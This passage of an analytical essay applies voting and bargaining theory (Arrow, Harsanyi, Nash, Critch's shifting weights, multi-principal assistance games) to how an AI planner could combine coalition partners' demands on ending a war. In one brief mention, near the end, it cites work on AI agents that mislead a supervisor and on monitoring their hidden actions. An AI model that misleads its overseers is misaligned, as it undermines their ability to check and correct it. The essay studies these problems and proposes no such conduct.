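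A side payment could therefore do more than a better voting rule. If A and B offered C a defense guarantee that raised C's value for a limited victory from 20 to 45, C would prefer limited victory to stopping now. Limited victory would then beat both other endings by two votes to one. In 1953 the United States used a similar promise to get South Korea to tolerate an armistice.

### Arrow's theorem

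Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better than majority voting. In his framework, a rule takes each partner's ranking of the endings, with ties allowed, and produces a joint result. He set five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a complete and consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
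- **Weak Pareto.** If every partner strictly prefers one ending to another, the joint ranking puts it higher.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no partner whose strict preferences the joint ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The joint ranking of any two endings depends on how the partners rank those two, and not on how they rank a third.

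Arrow's theorem states that with a finite number of partners and more than two endings, no rule satisfies all five conditions. It assumes that the rule receives only rankings, not how strongly anyone prefers one ending to another. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, the numerical value they place on an outcome, to another's.

Some coalitions have in practice given up non-dictatorship by letting one partner decide. In the 1991 Gulf War, Bush reserved for himself the decision on whether the war's purposes had been met. This arrangement avoids cycles, but a partner may refuse to join a coalition in which its preferences will never decide anything.

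Others have weakened the ordering condition by giving several members a veto. Allan Gibbard studied rules under which strict preferences must still be consistent but ties need not be. He showed that if the other four conditions hold, there must be a group of two or more partners such that the joint ranking puts one ending strictly above another whenever the whole group prefers it, and never does so against any member's wishes. NATO's consensus procedure works in much the same way. If A, B and C each had a veto, at least one of them would object to each comparison in the table, so the rule could not rank any two endings and the coalition would have no joint order to stop.

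A coalition could also restrict the domain by assuming that its members' preferences will be single-peaked. But it would have to adopt the rule before it knew their preferences, and preferences change during a war. In March, Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the Emirati president, said that his country was thinking beyond a ceasefire. By November, NDTV's *Gulf States Fear Wider War As US, Israel Weigh Fresh Strikes* quoted him as saying, "We are clearly seeking a political off-ramp."

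Dropping independence allows the Borda count, in which a partner's first choice gets three points, its second two and its third one. Here each ending gets six points, so the planner would still need a way to break the tie. A partner can also easily manipulate the Borda count by misreporting its ranking.

The most promising way around the theorem is to give the planner more information than Arrow allowed. The partners could grade each ending, say from "terrible" to "excellent", and the planner could choose the one with the highest median grade. If the numbers in the table served as grades, the medians would be 40 for stopping now, 60 for limited victory and 50 for removal. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a method based on this idea, insist that voters need a common language of grades. Governments may not have one. One government might use "terrible" for any ceasefire that another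 would call "acceptable", even if both would put up with it.

### Adding up the values

The simplest way to use the strength of the partners' preferences is to add them up. AI researchers often judge a shared strategy by such a sum. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) describes a hypothetical central planner that maximizes the sum of all the players' rewards, and compares this with maximizing their product. The table below compares several rules, including a weighted sum with weights of 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C, based on the troops each contributed.

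| Rule | Stop now | Limited victory | Removal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 150 | 170 | 160 | Limited victory |
| Sum weighted by troops | 45 | 49 | 67 | Removal |
| Value to the worst-off partner | 30 | 20 | 10 | Stop now |
| Equal sum, with A's values tripled | 310 | 290 | 180 | Stop now |

The last row shows a serious problem with the equal sum, because A can triple its numbers without changing its preferences. The planner could work out a partner's values by asking it about gambles. C values stopping now at 40, removal at 100 and limited victory at 20, so it should be indifferent between stopping now and a gamble with a 25 percent chance of removal and a 75 percent chance of limited victory. C's answers determine the relative size of the gaps between its values, but not the size of one point. A's tripled values of 240, 180 and 30 would lead to the same choices between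 gambles as its original values.

The choice of unit can therefore determine how the war ends. The equal sum is highest for limited victory if the planner multiplies A's values by a number between 0.8 and 2, for removal if the number is below 0.8, and for stopping now if it is above 2.

The economist John Harsanyi (2008) distinguished two kinds of comparison between people in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. He explained that a sum needs comparable differences, so that a gain of ten points means the same for everyone. A rule that protects the worst-off needs comparable levels, because it has to identify who is worst off. For example, adding 50 to all of A's values raises every sum by 50, so a planner using sums would make the same choice. But a planner protecting the worst-off partner would switch from stopping now to removal, because that partner would then get 30 from stopping now,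 20 from limited victory and 50 from removal.

Harsanyi thought such comparisons were difficult but meaningful, since people make them whenever they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He expected people to make more mistakes about those from very different backgrounds. Comparing governments is harder still, because a government's number may combine the safety of its citizens with its own chance of staying in office.

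One remedy is to rescale each partner's values so that its worst ending scores 0 and its best scores 1. The sums are then 1.25 for stopping now, 1.71 for limited victory and 1.33 for removal. But this makes the choice depend on which endings are on the list. Suppose the planner adds defeat, worth 10 to A, −60 to B and 20 to C. Nobody wants it, but it widens B's range and so shrinks the gaps between B's scores for the other endings. The sums become 1.85, 1.71 and 1.73, and stopping now wins, although no partner values the original endings any differently.

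The planner could also use money as a common unit by asking each government how much it would pay for each ending. A rich government can pay more than a poor one even for an ending it cares about less, so this method would give richer governments more weight.

A more patient partner can also carry more weight. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) considers an AI agent acting for several principals and evaluates its strategy by the sum of their payoffs, each discounted at that principal's own rate. Suppose a settlement gives each of two partners one point every year indefinitely. A partner that counts each year at 90 percent of the one before values this at 10 points, while one that counts it at 50 percent values it at 2. An agent maximizing the sum would therefore give the patient partner's gain from the settlement five times as much weight.

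### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, that seems to justify adding up utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people and rankings of lotteries, meaning choices with uncertain outcomes. Applied to a coalition, it has three assumptions:

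1. The planner's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each partner's ranking also obeys them.
3. If every partner finds one lottery at least as good as another, the planner does too. If at least one partner also strictly prefers it, the planner strictly prefers it.

By the theorem, the planner's ranking must match a weighted sum of the partners' expected utilities, with some positive weight for each partner. Setting a partner's weight is equivalent to choosing the scale of that partner's utility.

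The theorem does not determine the weights, and each ending in the table is best under some choice of them: limited victory under equal weights, removal under the troop weights, and stopping now under weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, obtain equal weights by adding anonymity, the condition that it makes no difference which person gets which utility. In a coalition, the planner would still have to decide what one point means for each government. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) obtains equal weights by assuming that each individual has a comparable extreme alternative outside the menu. For governments, the difficulty would be deciding which extremes are comparable.

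If a coalition relaxes the third assumption slightly, its rule stays close to a weighted sum. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, lets the planner go against a unanimous preference by up to a fixed number of points. If that limit is 4, the planner's value for every lottery is within 2 points of some weighted sum.

A coalition that wants to protect its worst-off partner could give up the first assumption, which the rule protecting that partner already breaks. A coin toss between limited victory and removal has an expected value of 35 for A, 70 for B and 60 for C. The lowest of these is 35, compared with 30 for the worst-off partner if the war stops now. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss above stopping now, although it ranks both possible results below stopping now. This violates expected utility theory. Some philosophers and economists think the theory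 is too strict for a ranking meant to be fair to several parties, since a fair chance may itself be worth something.

Allies have a better reason to give up the third assumption. Greaves cites an objection by Mongin and d'Aspremont, who argue that people's beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference as their tastes. Two governments might both support an offensive only because they predict conflicting results from it. A planner may reasonably decline to treat that as agreement.

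### Who should count for more

A coalition that adds values together has to choose how to weight them. The shares in this table are invented, but a war could easily produce differences of this size.

| Basis for the weights | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of states | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Limited victory |
| Troops | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Removal |
| Casualties | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Limited victory |
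| Population | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Stop now |
| Exposure to the enemy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Removal |

Weighting each partner's demands by the troops it supplies gives governments a reason to contribute, and gives the most influence to those whose soldiers would have to carry out the decision. The rule is also more likely to last, because it gives more say to a partner that supplies half the army and could do great damage by leaving. But it ignores other contributions, such as the American interceptors that Israel depended on in 2026. A partner could also increase its weight by sending troops late in the war, when the risk has fallen.

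Casualties are a better measure of sacrifice than troop numbers, but past losses do not show which ending is best from now on. Weighting the partners' demands by past losses would also give a government more influence if its general were careless with lives. Expected casualties would be more relevant, since they fall on the people the decision will put in danger. The planner would have to estimate them separately for each ending.

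Population weights treat citizens rather than states equally, which is attractive if each value is an average per person. But in the example, C's people face the greatest danger from the enemy and get only a tenth of the weight. With these weights, a large, distant country could stop the war whenever it liked.

The Gulf states are a strong case for weighting demands by exposure. By late March 2026 Iran had launched more than 4,700 projectiles at them, killing at least 30 people, according to The National. Their leaders insisted that they had played no role in the war. Weighting by troops would have given them no weight, even though they were asking for a say in the region's future security arrangements.

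But weighting partners by exposure can count that exposure twice. If the values are in comparable units, the 80-point gap between removal and limited victory already reflects C's danger, and multiplying that gap by a larger weight counts it again. Exposure weights make more sense if the planner has first rescaled every partner's values to the same range, because rescaling removes the information that C has more at stake.

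Equal weights for states are the easiest to agree on because nobody has to measure anything and no government has to accept a lower rank. They also fit the principle that states are legally equal. But they can give governments that contribute little a large combined share of the total weight. In Libya, 20 of NATO's 28 members did no bombing, and equal weights would have given them more than two-thirds of the weight in deciding when the bombing stopped.

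The partners would probably know which ending each set of weights favored, so they would choose between principles partly based on those endings. If they agreed on weights before the war, they would know less about which ending the weights would favor, but also less about who would bear the burden.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that avoids the problem of units and depends on what each side gets if talks fail. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational people of equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences. He assumed that the set of results they can reach is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that it includes every lottery between two available results. He then set three conditions:

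1. They do not settle for a result if another would be better for both.
2. If they would choose a result from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
3. If their situations are symmetric, they gain equally.

The only rule that satisfies these conditions chooses the result that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement (its outside option). The formula extends to three partners. With outside options of 5 for A, 20 for B and 10 for C, the product for limited victory is 55 × 70 × 10, or 38,500. Tripling A's values would triple its outside option and its gain, so all three products would triple and limited victory would still come first.

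C's outside option makes a great difference, however. It might rise because C builds better missile defenses or finds another ally.

| C's outside option | Stop now | Limited victory | Removal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,500 | 38,500 | 13,500 | Limited victory |
| 20 | 15,000 | 0 | 12,000 | Stop now |
| 30 | 7,500 | C rejects it | 10,500 | Removal |

When acting alone is worth 30 to C, it rejects a limited victory worth 20. The planner then chooses removal, C's favorite ending. C values the three endings as before, but leaving the coalition is now a better option for it. A coalition may find this result hard to defend as fair. It is still useful as a warning, because a planner that used the equal sum would keep recommending limited victory even though C would do better by leaving.

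The rule also gives less to a partner that fears risk. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two people divide a pie, and the Nash solution gives the risk-averse one only a third. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived the main rival rule from different axioms. It gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, so the risk-averse person gets about 38 percent of the pie. No ending in the three-partner table equalizes those fractions, but a planner could choose the ending whose lowest fraction is highest. With C's outside option at 10, stopping now would rank first, because even B would get a seventh of its largest possible gain.

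The table fits Nash's assumptions poorly because three fixed endings are not a convex set. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers usually assume convexity to ensure a unique solution. If the planner could use lotteries, the product would be highest with a 64 percent chance of limited victory and a 36 percent chance of removal. But no government could tell its citizens that it had drawn lots over whether to overthrow another state. A compromise on terms, such as a limited victory that also took away the enemy's missiles, might give the partners values similar to the lottery's.

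Nash also assumed that neither person could affect the other without the other's consent. Partners in a war can affect each other without consent, since A's departure would leave B and C facing more enemy troops. Each partner's outside option therefore depends on what the others would do after a split, and a partner could try to improve its position by threatening to make the others' options worse.

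Side payments would reduce the effect of outside options on how the war ends. Nash showed that two bargainers with a suitable common currency choose the deal with the largest total gain and then use money to split that gain equally. If points were transferable in the coalition, the partners would choose limited victory, worth 170 in total, and A and B would compensate C. With outside options totaling 35, each partner would gain 45 over its outside option, so C would end with 55, including a payment of 35. If C's outside option rose to 30, its payment would rise to about 48, but the ending would stay the same. The hard part is finding something A and B can give that C values as much as the safety it would give up.

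### The enemy and the people without a vote

The coalition needs the enemy's agreement to stop the war or win limited terms, although the table treats all three endings as available. In March 2026 an Iranian official called an American proposal "one-sided and unfair", and Iran demanded the closure of American bases in the Gulf. In the autumn the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said that if his enemies attacked again, Iran would decide when and on what conditions the fighting ended.

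If the enemy refuses limited terms but would accept a ceasefire, the remaining options under the equal sum are stopping now, which scores 150, and removing the government, which scores 160. The planner would then recommend overthrowing a government it had been ready to leave in place. This assumes removal would succeed. If a failed attempt were worth nothing to anyone, removal would score higher than stopping now only if its chance of success were above about 94 percent.

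The table also has no column for civilians in the enemy's country. Salem and Anderson cite an Iranian official's figure of more than 1,750 people killed by American and Israeli attacks in the first four weeks of the war. Suppose we added a fourth column for civilians there, with 60 for stopping now, 30 for limited victory and 20 for removal. The sums would become 210, 200 and 180, and the planner would choose to stop. With other numbers the planner might choose removal, because some of those civilians may want their government gone more than any partner does. Nobody could easily ask them during a war, and their government would be a poor judge of what they want.

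There is reason to doubt the Pareto conditions in both Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems when a decision affects people who have no vote. If A, B and C all preferred destroying the enemy's power grid to risking more of their own soldiers, any rule that met these conditions would rank that plan higher, however many civilians it killed. The partners could include those civilians' interests in the sum, or rule out such plans before comparing any values, as the laws of war already do for attacks aimed at civilians.

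## Different forecasts, false reports and the freedom to leave

The analysis so far assumes that the partners agree on their forecasts and report honestly. A planner in a real war could not count on either, or on the partners accepting its choice.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Suppose A and B are deciding whether to continue an offensive for another 60 days. A wants the enemy government to fall and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it will. A gains 10 points if the government falls and loses 10 if it doesn't. B wants the government weakened but still in charge, much as Saudi Arabia did with Iraq in 1991. Its payoffs are the reverse of A's, and it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the government will fall.

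A expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, which is +6. B makes the same calculation with the results swapped and also expects +6, so both vote to continue. But one will gain 10 and the other will lose 10, so under any shared forecast their expected gains sum to zero. If the fighting also takes 4 points from each, both still expect to gain 2, although the offensive is certain to leave them a combined 8 points worse off.

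Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argued that it should not bind society. His obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. The usual example in economics is a duel, which *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) cites as a case where differences in belief and taste cancel out.

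Partners can also adopt a voting rule for opposite reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both accept a two-thirds rule because each group believes more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. A coalition could agree on a stop rule in the same way, then find out at the first vote that half its members had misjudged the others.

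A and B might answer that they are entitled to take risks with their own forces. That defense would be reasonable if they were betting their own money, but soldiers would bear the losses. The planner could at least tell each government why the other agreed. If A learned that B expects the enemy to hold, it might lower its own forecast.

### Choosing one forecast

The planner could instead use a forecast of its own, such as 50 percent, the average of the two. It would then expect each partner to lose 4 points and would call off the offensive, although both governments want it. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that this conflict is general. They considered procedures that combine the members' beliefs into one belief and their values into one set of values, then maximize expected utility. They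 required the procedure to keep any belief that all members share and to guarantee a Pareto optimal result, one that no alternative could improve for one member without making it worse for another. Only dictatorial ways of combining the beliefs meet these conditions.

The offensive illustrates why. Suppose the planner's forecast lies anywhere between 20 and 80 percent and its weights for A and B add up to 1. When fighting costs each partner 4, the planner will continue only if one partner has more than five-sixths of the weight. When it costs 5.9, both partners still expect to gain 0.1, but the planner will continue only if one of them has more than 99 percent of the weight. The planner would have to give one partner all the weight to approve every such agreement.

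Danan and colleagues found that even if each government gives a range of probabilities instead of a single number, a planner that respects every unanimous preference can give all the partners some weight only if their ranges overlap. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets each person regard some forecasts in the range as more plausible than others, and finds that overlap is then not enough. They must all share a forecast that each considers most plausible. If partner A's most plausible forecast is 70 percent and partner B's is 69, the planner has to ignore one of them completely. The result assumes that each person cares about something that leaves the others indifferent, which is probably true of governments.

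A planner could respect fewer of the members' agreements, since the trouble comes from respecting all of them. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) weakens the unanimity requirement to exclude spurious agreement, and derives rules that keep every combination of forecasts the members find plausible. A planner using these rules might often be unable to rank two plans, which would be little help to a commander who must decide quickly.

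In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) keeps a single forecast and requires only a minimal form of the Pareto condition. He finds that a group can then both choose and learn from evidence rationally only if it adds up its members' values and combines their forecasts geometrically. With equal weights, forecasts of 90 and 50 percent combine to 75 percent, compared with a simple average of 70.

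The geometric forecast has an advantage when news arrives. Suppose the planner receives a report that is half as likely if the enemy government is about to fall as if it isn't. The geometric forecast drops to 60 percent whether the planner combines the forecasts before or after the partners take account of the report. The simple average gives 54 percent in one order and 58 percent in the other, so a partner could gain by arguing about the order.

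### Letting the weights shift

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, avoids choosing a single forecast. He considers two parties who build a machine to act for both, and one of his examples is a pair of nations, "allies or adversaries". They agree on its policy in advance, know each other's beliefs and have stopped changing each other's minds. Each party judges a policy by its own forecast. Critch proves that under any Pareto optimal policy the machine has to do two things:

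- judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs
- shift weight toward the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes

At every step the machine picks the action with the highest sum of *w* × *P* × *E* over the parties. Here *w* is a party's starting weight, *P* is the probability, under the party's beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, and *E* is the value the party now expects from the action. If the parties have the same beliefs, *P* is always equal for both, so their relative weights never change. Harsanyi's fixed weights are this special case.

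Critch illustrates the theorem with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed right, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, while an even split would give each 20. No robot with fixed weights can carry out this plan, because it would divide a red cake and a green one by the same standard.

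In the war, A and B start with weights of 0.5 each. A forecasts an 80 percent chance that the enemy government will collapse within 60 days, and B forecasts a 20 percent chance. If the government survives, multiplying each weight by the probability given to survival, 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, gives 0.1 and 0.4. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives new weights of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. If both made the same forecasts for the next 60 days and the government survived again, A's weight would fall to about 0.06.

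The change in weights can easily reverse a decision. Suppose partner A rates fighting on 30 points above stopping, and partner B rates stopping 20 points above fighting on. With equal weights, the planner chooses to fight on, by 15 points to 10. With weights of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, it chooses to stop, by 16 points to 6.

It seems odd that a government should have more say over a war's aims because it was right about the enemy's endurance, and Critch admits that the result is somewhat counterintuitive. He argues that both parties want the arrangement beforehand because each expects to win the bet, and that any other policy could be changed in a way both would prefer.

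But the bet is a case of spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob each expect 27, or 54 in total, but the robot gives 30 to one of them and nothing to the other, whatever the cake's color. An even split would have given them 40 in total. A coalition has good reason to use shifting weights only if it thinks partners are entitled to bet against each other with the course of the war as the stake.

### A deadline, and why the loser may leave

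The partners could settle the same disagreement by agreeing to fight for 60 days and then stop if the government is still in power. A would accept because it expects to win by then, and B because it expects the fighting to stop at the deadline.

A deadline is easier to check than a set of weights, since everyone can see whether the date has passed and the government has fallen. It is also cruder, because it ends the offensive on day 60 even if the government would have fallen on day 61. A planner with shifting weights uses every report it receives, and the weights affect all its later decisions, including the decision to stop. Partner A may therefore lose its influence through a series of small events that it never thought of as bets.

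Either arrangement gives B a reason to want the offensive to fail, and B's pilots are taking part in it. They could fly fewer missions and blame the weather. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) leaves to future work the case in which the principals keep some active control over the system. Coalition partners would almost certainly keep some control, because the planner would depend on their forces.

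*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the theorem on a simulated frozen lake. An agent moved across a grid on behalf of two principals who wanted it to reach different goals. One principal believed every move would succeed, and the other believed a fifth of moves would slip.

When the ice was not slippery, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal. It turned toward the first principal's goal after eight successful moves in a row, a run that the second principal's beliefs made only about 17 percent likely. When the ice was slippery, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had been certain that this could not happen, so that principal's weight immediately fell to zero. A government that calls victory certain would risk losing all its weight in the same way.

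Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would judge its prospects along the way, because a losing party "may be tempted to end cooperation". They used 100 simulated runs from each position. On firm ice, the second principal remained hopeful until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. The principals could not leave, so the experiment shows when the temptation would arise but not how it would affect the bargain.

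In a made-up example of the damage it can do, each partner gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning the bet and can expect 40 if the coalition breaks up.

| Arrangement | Winner gets | Loser gets | Each expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compromise | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Full bet, and the loser stays | 80 | 10 | 66 |
| Full bet, but the loser leaves | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Limited bet | 55 | 45 | 53 |

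The full bet looks best until one partner loses it. The loser can then get 10 by staying or 40 by leaving, and if it leaves, the winner is also worse off than under the compromise. Partners who foresee this should choose the limited bet, which never gives the loser less than it could get by leaving. Critch and Russell, who discuss contracts as well as machines, add a similar condition. They say their approach could help negotiations if the principals stay willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled.

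### When a lie pays

A partner that dislikes the planner's choice may not need to leave, because it can misreport its values. In the three-partner table, with equal weights, limited victory totals 170 and removing the enemy government totals 160. If C reports 0 for limited victory instead of its true 20, that option's total drops to 150 and the planner chooses removal, which C values at 100.

If A correctly guesses what C is doing, it can report 75 for limited victory instead of 60, and limited victory wins again with 165. This is the ending that honest reports would have produced. If A guesses wrong, the planner may choose a different one.

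A better formula cannot remove the problem entirely. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, concerns rules that meet four conditions:

- The rule picks a single ending from the partners' reports, without using chance.
- At least three endings are possible results.
- The partners may rank the endings in any way.
- No partner can ever get an ending it prefers by misreporting its ranking.

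The only such rules are dictatorships, in which one partner always gets its favorite among the possible results. The theorem shows only that someone could gain by lying under some combination of preferences. Lying may not help in a particular war, and a partner may not know enough about the others to do it well.

Dropping a condition helps in some cases. If there are only two possible endings, partners in a majority vote have no reason to lie. The same is true if their preferences are single-peaked and the median partner's favorite wins. Gibbard later showed that allowing chance adds little. The planner could draw a partner by lot and let it choose, or draw two endings by lot and hold a vote between them. In the three-partner example, both methods would give each ending a one-in-three chance, which is no better than picking an ending at random.

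### Assistance games with several principals

An assistance game is a model in which a robot has to help a person but doesn't know what the person wants and must learn it by watching. With one person, both sides want the robot to learn the truth. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different preferences. The robot tries to maximize a measure of their joint welfare, such as the sum of their payoffs, but each person wants it to serve him. The paper shows that the impossibility results for voting carry over when people care much less about the demonstrations they give the robot to learn from than about what it does later. A coalition partner can therefore mislead the planner through its actions as well as its words.

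Their simulation put two people in a small grid world with three features they could value. One of them cared about the first two features. The best strategy was to behave honestly if the other cared only about the first feature, but misleading behavior worked better if the other cared only about the third and their interests didn't overlap. This is a problem for a coalition, because the planner would get the least reliable information about the disputes it most needed to settle.

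A second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that a person can very quickly compute the best way to mislead a common family of learning methods. These methods match the robot's behavior to the average of the demonstrations, so a person can pull the average toward his own preferences by acting as if he liked something more than he does. A government with its own AI system could do the same to a shared planner.

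### Payments, audits and costly conduct

The best-known remedy is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each partner pays an amount equal to the loss its report causes the others. Suppose partners can make payments in the points used in the table. Without C, A and B would get a total of 150 from limited victory, their best ending. If C's lie leads the planner to choose removal, they get only 60, so C must pay 90. The lie gains C only 80, because it replaces an ending worth 20 to C with one worth 100, so C ends up 10 worse off than if it had told the truth.

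Honest partners also pay under this rule. A and B each owe 40 because each tips the choice to limited victory from an ending that the other two together would prefer. Simply returning that money to the partners would give them a new reason to lie. C, which is unhappy with the result, gets nothing. The rule also depends on a common unit of value, which governments may not have.

A partner may also want to hurt its allies. If C reports 109 for removal instead of 100, the planner still chooses limited victory and C still pays nothing, but A's payment rises from 40 to 49. C might do this if it expects to be A's rival after the war. *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (2023) studies rules that prevent such behavior. When everyone shares one outcome, as partners in a war do, the only such rules are again dictatorships or rules that choose between two outcomes, even with payments.

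Audits could catch large lies. Fickinger and colleagues mention models of partial verification, in which the system detects a report that is too far from the truth. If C lies only about limited victory, its report has to be off by more than 10 points to change the result, so an audit accurate to within 10 points would stop it. But C could split the lie between two outcomes. If it lowers limited victory from 20 to 14 and raises removal from 100 to 106, removal wins by 166 to 164. To catch this, the auditors would have to measure a government's wishes to within 5 points on a scale of 100, which seems unachievable.

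The penalties would be weak too. Suppose auditors catch C's lie one time in four and restore limited victory when they do. The penalty would have to exceed 240 points to deter a lie that gains C 80. The coalition's harshest penalty is expulsion, and C would lose only 10 points by it, because C values limited victory at 20 and could expect 10 on its own.

Auditors could judge forecasts more easily, since forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. They could also watch what partners do. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) distinguishes hidden information, held before a deal, from hidden actions taken after it. It recommends screening for hidden information and monitoring for hidden actions, and warns that checking often takes a lot of resources. The paper is about AI agents that mislead a supervisor. In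 a coalition, governments would instead be misleading an AI system, and B's half-hearted pilots would be a hidden action.

Inferring what people want from actions that have consequences for them looks more promising in theory. Fickinger and colleagues point out that people often have to live with the results of their own demonstrations. In their simplest case, a person who misleads the robot loses at least one point during the demonstration and can gain at most *M* points from the robot's later choice. If he cares more than *M* times as much about the demonstration points as about the later ones, honesty is always best. Smaller personal stakes also reduce manipulation. With three voters choosing among three options by plurality, the researchers found that a third of the possible preferences were open to manipulation when votes had no direct consequences, and only a ninth when the consequences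 counted as much as the result.

A planner could therefore give more weight to demands that a government has backed with sacrifices. If C says it will accept only removal but keeps its army at home, the planner has reason to doubt it. But C would be fully deterred from lying only if the conduct needed to mislead the planner lost it more than the 80 points it hopes to gain. A government may also send few troops because it is poor, expects the offensive to fail, or has an election coming.

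A partner's conduct also tends to reveal its first choice but little about its second. In the example, the planner would learn that A wants to stop, B wants a limited victory and C wants removal, which is a three-way tie. Fickinger and colleagues avoid this problem by letting people take turns controlling the robot and refusing to carry out the same person's choice twice, so each person has to show what they want next. A coalition cannot do the same, because it cannot try out one ending of a war and then ask for another.

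### False threats to leave

A partner can also lie about its outside option. Critch lists this among the unsolved problems with his approach, because Alice may exaggerate what she could get elsewhere so that Bob gives her more weight. Under the Nash bargaining rule, C could get removal by claiming that it expects 30 points on its own when the true figure is 10.

The planner can check this claim more easily than it can check C's values, because it would know how much of C's ammunition and air cover comes from its partners and could estimate how long C would last without them. It could then discard any ending that gives a partner less than its verified outside option and apply the equal sum to the rest. C would no longer gain by bluffing, but a proven outside option of 30 would rule out limited victory, and removal would win by 160 to 150. That would give C a reason to build up its own stocks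 for fighting alone, perhaps weakening the joint war effort.

### An enemy that knows the rule

In past wars, enemies made offers to partners whose departure would free troops. An enemy that knows a planner's rule could end the war without persuading anyone to leave. Suppose it wants the coalition to stop now and can promise one partner something extra if it does, such as cheap oil. The offer must change the planner's choice, and the partner must prefer stopping with the offer to what the planner would otherwise choose, or it could refuse. The cheapest offers for the three-partner table are these:

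| Rule | Choice without an offer | Cheapest partner to approach | What the offer must be worth to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | Limited victory | A or C | more than 20 |
| Sum weighted by troops | Removal | C | more than 60 |
| Majority votes, with removal in the second vote | Removal | B | more than 20 |
| Nash product | Limited victory | C | more than 21 |

The best target depends on the rule, even though the partners' wishes stay the same. Under majority voting it is B, whose vote decides between stopping and removal. Under the troop weights it is C, which has half the weight but is hard to win over because it has so much to gain from removal.

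An enemy's offer can be good for the coalition. If A really receives something worth 21, stopping now is worth 171 to the partners in total, one point more than limited victory. B's value would fall from 90 to 30, but that is still better than the 20 it could expect alone, so it would probably stay. The danger is that the enemy may only have to keep the offer believable until the troops have gone home. It may not even have to convince A, which already prefers to stop and could use a vague promise as an excuse to report that stopping is worth 101 to it instead of 80.

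Shifting weights would give an enemy more ways to influence the planner, because the enemy causes many of the events that the planner observes. Once the enemy's government has survived the 60 days, a point offered to B counts four times as much as a point offered to A. If B had predicted that the enemy would respect a truce and A had predicted that it would cheat, the enemy could respect the truce until most of the weight had moved to B, and then make B an offer.

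The rule would be hard to keep secret. The partners need to know it before they can trust it, and Critch's theorem assumes that they know the machine's whole policy. Staff in several capitals would have to handle the reports it uses. An enemy could learn a good deal about it by making small offers and watching how the coalition responded.

A safer course is to make the enemy's private offers less useful. The partners could promise to tell one another about every approach from the enemy, as Britain proposed in 1943, and the planner could count a concession only after the enemy had delivered it. But a partner that stood to gain from a private offer would still have a reason to hide it. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) finds that when several principals each set rules to get honest reports, an arbitrarily small change in one principal's rules can destroy the incentive for honesty under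 another's. An enemy who rewarded a partner based on the planner's decision would be setting a competing rule of this kind, and the other partners might never learn of it.

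## What a shared planner could be allowed to decide

Partners can mislead a planner that combines their demands, and an enemy that knows how the planner combines them can exploit it. The amount of harm depends on what the governments let the planner decide. They could let it choose how a war ends, ask it only for proposals, or use it to find out where they disagree. Armed forces already plan with AI, but for other purposes.

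### Planning software already in use

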